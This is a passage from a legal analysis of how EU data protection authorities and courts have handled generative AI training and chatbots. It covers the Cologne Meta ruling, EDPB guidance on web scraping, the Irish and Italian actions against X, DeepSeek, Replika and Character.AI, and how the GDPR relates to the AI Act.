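**Necessity.** Processing is necessary if it serves the purpose and no less intrusive method would do so equally well. According to the EDPB, a developer that could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data fails this step. The Verbraucherzentrale argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only the conversations with its AI, and that it had to justify each item. According to the judgment on Verbraucherzentrale NRW's website, the court found no sufficiently reliable alternative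 and refused to impose conditions that nobody could meet. Meta had the burden of proof, but in urgent proceedings it had only to show that its account was more likely than not. A full trial with expert evidence could reach a different result on this point.

The last step is to balance the controller's interest against the effects on people, taking into account whether they could reasonably expect the processing. A line in a privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation. The EDPB counts measures as safeguards only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Its examples include an unconditional opt-out before training, a waiting period between collecting the data and using them, and replacing real names with invented ones.

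The Cologne court found that users could expect AI training on content they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, but not on older posts, partly because social networks such as Meta's protect accounts against scraping. At the hearing, Hamburg's data protection commissioner preferred 27 May 2025 as the dividing line. The court still allowed Meta to use the older posts because they were already public and users had about six weeks to object or make them private.

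People who appeared in somebody else's posts had no such protection. Only the account holder could object or change the settings, and schools, nurseries and other institutions could not object for their accounts at all. The court acknowledged this, and also that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent, but it still judged the danger of concrete harm to be small. Meta had said that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would fade. This is the least convincing part of the balancing, because the court relied on the right to object to justify the use of older posts, and people who appear in other users' posts do not have that right.

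The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing. Before the hearing, however, the Hamburg authority had opened its own urgent proceedings and intended to stop Meta from training on German users' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). This was consistent with the authority's 2024 paper, because training uses personal data regardless of what the finished model contains. Meta began training on 27 May as planned. The Cologne ruling is final, but according to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the parties can still bring separate main proceedings.

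### Sensitive data and the draft on web scraping

The Cologne court also had to address sensitive data, which the EDPB had left out of its opinion, because it was sure that Meta's training set would contain some. An exception covers what users publicly write about their own health or politics, since they have manifestly made that information public, but it does not cover what they write about others.

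For data about others, the court relied on a 2019 Court of Justice judgment that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only after the person concerned makes a request. The Cologne judges thought the ban similarly needed "activation" by a request before it applied to AI training, although heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that they were not entirely sure. They left open the possibility of a referral to the Court of Justice in the main proceedings. They argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe, which lawmakers could not have wanted when they passed the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. But the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, as the court noted, and lawmakers could have written an exception if they had wanted one.

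The EDPB discusses the same search-engine judgment in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft of 7 July. It accepts that the judgment can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally despite its precautions. But the developer cannot simply wait for requests. It has to filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, test the model against extraction and monitor its output. The EDPB's reading is therefore stricter than the Cologne court's.

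On the legal basis, the draft treats legitimate interest as the usual choice for private companies that scrape the web, because they can rarely obtain consent. Its worked examples are more definite than anything in the 2024 opinion:

- A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interest.
- A company that builds a text generator from freely accessible content, which people have manifestly made public, will generally pass the balancing test if it also respects copyright, limits memorisation, helps people to exercise their rights and publishes its sources.
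- People who upload data to a platform that forbids scraping for AI cannot reasonably expect others to scrape it for that purpose.

The EDPB has also become stricter about scraping websites that object to it, for instance through robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator specifies what automated programs should not access. In 2024 it listed respecting such objections as a possible extra safeguard. In the new draft it treats this as part of data minimisation, a basic duty of every controller. If the final version keeps this change, developers will find it harder to argue that complying with robots.txt is an extra measure that should count in their favour in the balancing test.

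Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily remove what a model has learned, but objects that the requirements do not always reflect this. The duty to delete sensitive data partly answers the objection, since it can apply once the developer has identified the data. Removing data from a trained model remains an unsolved problem, and the EDPB mostly relies on output filters until better methods exist. The EDPB took comments on the scraping draft until 30 October 2026, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the same closing date for the anonymisation draft.

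### Models built on unlawfully processed data

The DPC's last question concerned a model whose developer had no valid legal basis for the training. The EDPB first noted that authorities can act against the training itself by imposing a fine, temporarily restricting processing or ordering the developer to erase part of the data. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB then considered later use of the model.

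If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority has to decide whether training and use are separate activities and how far the unlawful training affects the use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the use, the unlawful training has to count against it in the balancing test.

If another company uses the model, it has to make an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data. The EDPB expects it to consider, for example, whether the data came from a breach and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The Garante's decision against OpenAI was such a finding until the Rome court annulled it. The check should be more thorough where the use poses greater risks. A provider's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law is evidence of compliance but is not conclusive.

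If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. The Hamburg authority had reached a similar result for all language models, but the EDPB requires proof for each one. Authorities can still punish the original training. National law may be stricter. The EDPB pointed to Italy's data protection code, which prohibits the use of unlawfully processed data.

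### Flexibility and legal certainty

Developers can reasonably complain that the EDPB's case-by-case approach gives them little certainty. The EDPB set no extraction rate that counts as insignificant and no test that a model must pass, so a company can pay for elaborate safeguards and learn only in an investigation that they were inadequate. The EDPB argues that models vary widely and the technology changes quickly. That argument is persuasive for anonymity, because an internal tool and a public model face different attackers, and a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date.

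It is less persuasive for the legal questions. Whether training and use count as separate activities depends little on the state of technology, and the EDPB could have set a default rule. The DPC had asked for the opinion because the authorities had no common position. Yet five months after the EDPB adopted it, the DPC let Meta proceed while Hamburg prepared to intervene.

The worked examples in the draft scraping guidelines reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, said that the guidelines "do not answer every question" but offer important guidance for platform operators. Meta got the certainty it needed in 2025 through months of talks with its lead authority, and a smaller developer may not have the same access.

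## Whether data protection authorities became regulators of generative AI

Meta negotiated the terms of its AI training with a data protection authority partly because Europe did not yet have a working AI regulator. In a 2023 article, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, had argued that data protection authorities were "de facto" regulating generative AI. Legislators were still debating AI laws, but chatbot developers were already processing personal data at every stage, from training to the chatbots' answers. Data protection law therefore applied, and independent authorities already had the power to enforce it. Italy had stopped ChatGPT for a month, and authorities in Canada, Japan and South Korea had also looked into it. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* makes a similar argument about the years since.

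Whether she was right depends on whether regulating means changing what companies do, stating general rules, or making binding decisions that hold up in court. The table lists the main cases after ChatGPT.

| Case | Date | Authority and legal tool | Result or latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: posts used to train Grok | August 2024 | Irish DPC; urgent application to the High Court | Permanent undertaking by X in September 2024 |
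| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Garante; order limiting processing | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Replika | 2025 | Garante; fine | €5 million |
| X: Grok's training data | April 2025 | Irish DPC; formal inquiry | Gathering information at the end of 2025 |
| X: sexualised images made with Grok | February 2026 | Irish DPC; formal inquiry | Inquiry opened |
| Character.AI | July 2026 | Garante; fine | €158,000 |
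| AI agents: training on private messages | December 2026 | Irish DPC; talks with companies | Commitments from several companies |

### Changing what companies do

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took the social network X to court over Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. X had been using European users' public posts to train Grok since 7 May. Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend processing when people's rights need urgent protection. No lead authority had taken such a step before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

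Ms Justice Reynolds agreed on 8 August that the matter was urgent. She noted that X seemed to accept that extra safeguards were needed, but had introduced them months after the processing began and had not given them to all users at once. X agreed to suspend its use of the data. On 4 September it made the commitment permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

X promised less than some reports suggest. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), X undertook to delete, and not to process, the data it had gathered for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch 'illegal' AI training plan* describes a permanent halt to training Grok on the public posts of X's 60 million EU users, and Pinsent Masons describes a similarly broad commitment. NOYB, which had complained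 to nine other authorities, objected that the DPC had not pursued the core violations. The DPC had obtained the undertaking within a month, but no judge had decided whether X broke the law.

DeepSeek was a harder case because the company did not want to negotiate. Andrews writes in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the consumer group Euroconsumers took its concerns to the Garante first because it expected the Garante to act, given its record. DeepSeek told the Garante that the GDPR did not apply to its chatbot. The Garante then ordered the two Chinese companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the ban was still in place more than a year later and DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market.

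Other authorities took milder measures. The Lithuanian authority told residents to avoid the app or think carefully before using it, and the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations. In South Korea, where the authority also suspended the service, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and offered to cooperate on changes. A temporary ban is most useful as leverage against a company that wants to return. The Italian order against DeepSeek protected people by keeping the service out, but unlike the ChatGPT order, it did not lead to a better service.

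The Garante has used the same power against smaller services. In 2025 it limited data processing by a British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that generates nude images of people. It also warned people who use tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to create deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*.

Much of the influence of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) comes from talks with companies before they launch a product. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this a voluntary, "quasi-regulatory" sandbox and distinguishes it from formal inquiries. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, citing a talk by deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan, says the DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025.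 AI made up a quarter of the DPC's contacts with controllers, and 79 per cent of that AI work concerned generative AI.

The DPC starts many of these talks itself. In 2025 it initiated 200 of its 352 supervision engagements directly related to technology companies, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These figures measure the DPC's activity but are little evidence of how much companies changed.

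The talks of late 2026 had a more concrete result. They concerned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and may have access to the user's email and direct messages. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what other people have written to the user, probably without their knowledge. In November, X confirmed that it had suspended training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about people other than the user. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* relays this account from Politico.

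On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages but had committed not to. Its *statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) does not name the companies. It also reports that several had agreed not to train on sensitive data, such as health records, and that talks on this were continuing.

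This is good evidence for Zanfir-Fortuna's claim. The DPC changed a plan that could have affected millions of people, including many who had never used an AI agent, and did so without a fine. But outsiders can't check commitments by unnamed companies, so the result depends on monitoring by the DPC, which has promised further action where necessary.

### Rules without a final ruling

The authorities have stated many rules. Besides Opinion 28/2024 and the two sets of draft guidelines from July 2026, the DPC said in its December statement that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". Companies under Irish supervision would be unwise to ignore that. But the DPC said it in a press announcement, without the facts and reasons that a formal decision would contain, and no court has had to consider whether it is right in every case.

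The two Irish inquiries into X could lead to such decisions. The DPC opened the first in April 2025 under section 110 of the Data Protection Act. According to the Data Protection Commission (2025), the inquiry is examining whether X lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok's models. It also covers transparency and the GDPR's limits on using data for a new purpose. By the end of the year, X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information. The 2024 settlement with X, reached in less than a month, did not resolve any of these issues.

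The second inquiry began in February 2026, after X users had prompted Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. The Data Protection Commission (2026) said it would examine X's compliance with the basic principles of processing, the requirement for a legal basis, data protection by design, and the duty to assess a project's risks beforehand. The last two allow the DPC to ask why X released the feature in that form, as well as what happened to each photo.

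The European Commission is also investigating X over the images under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. The two investigations concern the same events but different duties. Vergnolle (2026) discusses the Commission's investigation in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* and cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users generated with Grok and spread on X.

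Italy has gone further with fines. In February 2023, before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Replika, a virtual companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data. In 2025, more than two years after that order, it fined Replika's American maker, Luka, €5 million over its legal basis, its privacy notice and the lack of age checks. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, €158,000, an amount that would hardly deter a large company.

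These fines show that the annulled OpenAI fine was not the only one on a generative AI service. The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum article, which ends with "One Fine, Zero Survivors", is therefore too sweeping. In the text, Christakis limits the claim to decisions about the period when generative AI first launched to the public.

Large fines often fare badly in court. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon for targeted advertising. The court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but held that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. In Ireland, TikTok has appealed against fines of €530 million over data transfers to China, and Meta went to court in December 2025 over a decision on access to data that was still a preliminary draft. AI companies can use the same defences, although none of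 these three cases is about AI.

The setbacks in Rome and Luxembourg concerned how an authority reached its decision, and neither court held that the company had complied with the GDPR. Authorities therefore still have room to issue better-prepared decisions, but they can lose years of work even when they are right about the law.

### Quick results and their critics

The best argument for the authorities' role is that nobody else could have acted as quickly. When ChatGPT appeared, the AI Act was still a draft, but data protection authorities already had staff, powers and the ability to impose fines under the GDPR. Christakis credits them with the changes OpenAI made in 2023, Meta's pause and the X undertaking. He also thinks that their pressure helped persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe, and that the companies would not have done any of this voluntarily.

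That last point goes too far, since OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary before the Italian order. A more serious objection is that quick results often come from a settlement, as in the X case, which binds only the company that signs it and leaves its competitors unsure what they must do. But for people whose data a company was about to use, an imperfect promise in August 2024 was more useful than even the best judgment would have been several years later.

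Christakis worries that authorities keep publishing papers on web scraping and training but rarely take the formal decisions that would show the whole market what the rules are. The Replika and Character.AI fines weaken this criticism, and so does the Irish DPC's supervision, because companies that change a product before launch leave less to punish. On training, however, he is largely right. The DPC received the question of OpenAI's legal basis in 2024 and opened its inquiry into X's in 2025, but neither has yet given developers a precedent.

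Judith Arnal, an economist, argues the opposite, that the authorities intervene too much and in too many different ways. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal 2025) blames the divided application of the GDPR, not the law itself, for holding back innovation. She counts up to 46 different views: 27 from the member states, 16 from the German states and three from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Her main comparison is with the UK, which kept broadly the same law after leaving the EU but has a single authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Meta paused its AI training in both places. It announced on 13 September 2024 that it could go ahead in the UK, but had to wait until May 2025 in the EU.

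The delay is real, but the comparison with the UK proves less than Arnal suggests. She writes that the UK determined that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, yet she also notes that the ICO gave no regulatory approval and left Meta to ensure that it complied. Training started earlier in the UK, but with less certainty for Meta than "determined" implies. Meta also used the extra months in the EU to add safeguards. Arnal expects smaller companies to suffer most, but she supports this with open letters from business leaders rather than figures.

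The figure of 46 also overstates the problem for a company with an EU establishment, because such a company has a single lead authority. It fits DeepSeek much better, since one country banned the service while others investigated or issued warnings. Arnal proposes giving the EDPB more resources and the power to settle such questions with binding decisions. That would help with disagreements of this kind, but it would do less for the fine on Amazon, which failed because of one authority's own reasoning.

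### Harms that are not about personal data

Another criticism is that data protection law is the wrong tool. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) argues that the GDPR, adopted in 2016, already fits generative AI poorly. Consent is impractical for scraped data, developers can't stop a chatbot from inventing facts, and removing one person's data from a model may require retraining it. In her view, compliance with the accuracy rules "appears unattainable".

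The GDPR's wording is less strict than that. It requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so an authority can ask for warnings, filters and a working complaints form without demanding a chatbot that never makes mistakes. The rules on erasure are harder to reconcile with how models work, so G'sell's criticism is stronger there. But the difficulty of complying doesn't necessarily make the law obsolete, since it may mean that developers should collect less data.

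Many of the harms people fear from AI have little to do with personal data. A model can help someone plan a cyberattack without revealing anything about any individual. When Grok makes a sexualised image from a real person's photo, the image involves personal data and the DPC can investigate it. An equally abusive image of someone who does not exist may be a crime, but the GDPR is of little use against it.

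Data protection authorities can argue that their law covers more than its name suggests. The Garante used it to demand age checks from ChatGPT and Replika, and the Irish inquiry into the images concerns a product's design. Chatbots process personal data whenever people talk about themselves, so an authority nearly always has some grounds to act. But it has to frame every concern as a problem with data, and a companion chatbot could be bad for a lonely teenager even if it had an excellent privacy policy and a sound legal basis for processing data.

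### Who enforces which law

The AI Act covers some of these harms, and several bodies share its enforcement. Each country must appoint market surveillance authorities to check that AI systems comply with the Act. In July 2024 the EDPB asked governments to give data protection authorities this role for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, border control and the courts, and to make them the single point of contact for the public and for other authorities.

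Governments have only partly followed this advice. Italy's AI law, no. 132 of September 2025, gave the main roles to the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency rather than to the Garante, which had done more than any other authority to bring generative AI under the law. The Garante kept its powers under the GDPR. TechTarget's *GDPR, EU AI Act will overlap as businesses face enforcement* reports that Spain opted for a new AI authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has functions under a 2026 law on AI, but its *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* describes the legislation on supervision and enforcement powers as still "forthcoming".

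The European Commission is the main AI Act regulator for the models behind chatbots. It alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2026), and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which need not involve personal data. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

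The data protection authorities have lost their near-monopoly on regulating chatbots, but they keep their powers under the GDPR. A developer may now have to answer to the Commission for its model's risks and to the Irish DPC for the personal data in its training set.

The EU has also changed how data protection authorities work together, through a regulation on GDPR procedure that was adopted in November 2025 and will apply from April 2027. It normally gives the lead authority in a cross-border case 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more months for complex cases, and gives companies and complainants clearer rights to be heard. This should help with the delays that Christakis and Arnal both criticise. Arnal would also like the EDPB's general opinions to be binding, but the regulation does not make them so.

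The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, could matter more. Its AI Act amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI "nudification" tools from December 2026. They did not change the GDPR's rules on training.

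The GDPR changes are in a separate proposal that has not become law. The Commission wants the GDPR to state that legitimate interest can justify developing and operating AI, subject to the usual balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite precautions, which would address the problem the Cologne court struggled with in the Meta case. Developers would still have to show that their safeguards were adequate, so authorities would keep much of their discretion.

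The proposed definition of personal data could limit the authorities' reach more, especially over companies that use a model somebody else trained. Information would be personal data for the company holding it only if that company could realistically identify the person. The Commission says this would write *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the definition, arguing that it went beyond the case law and would narrow the concept of personal data.
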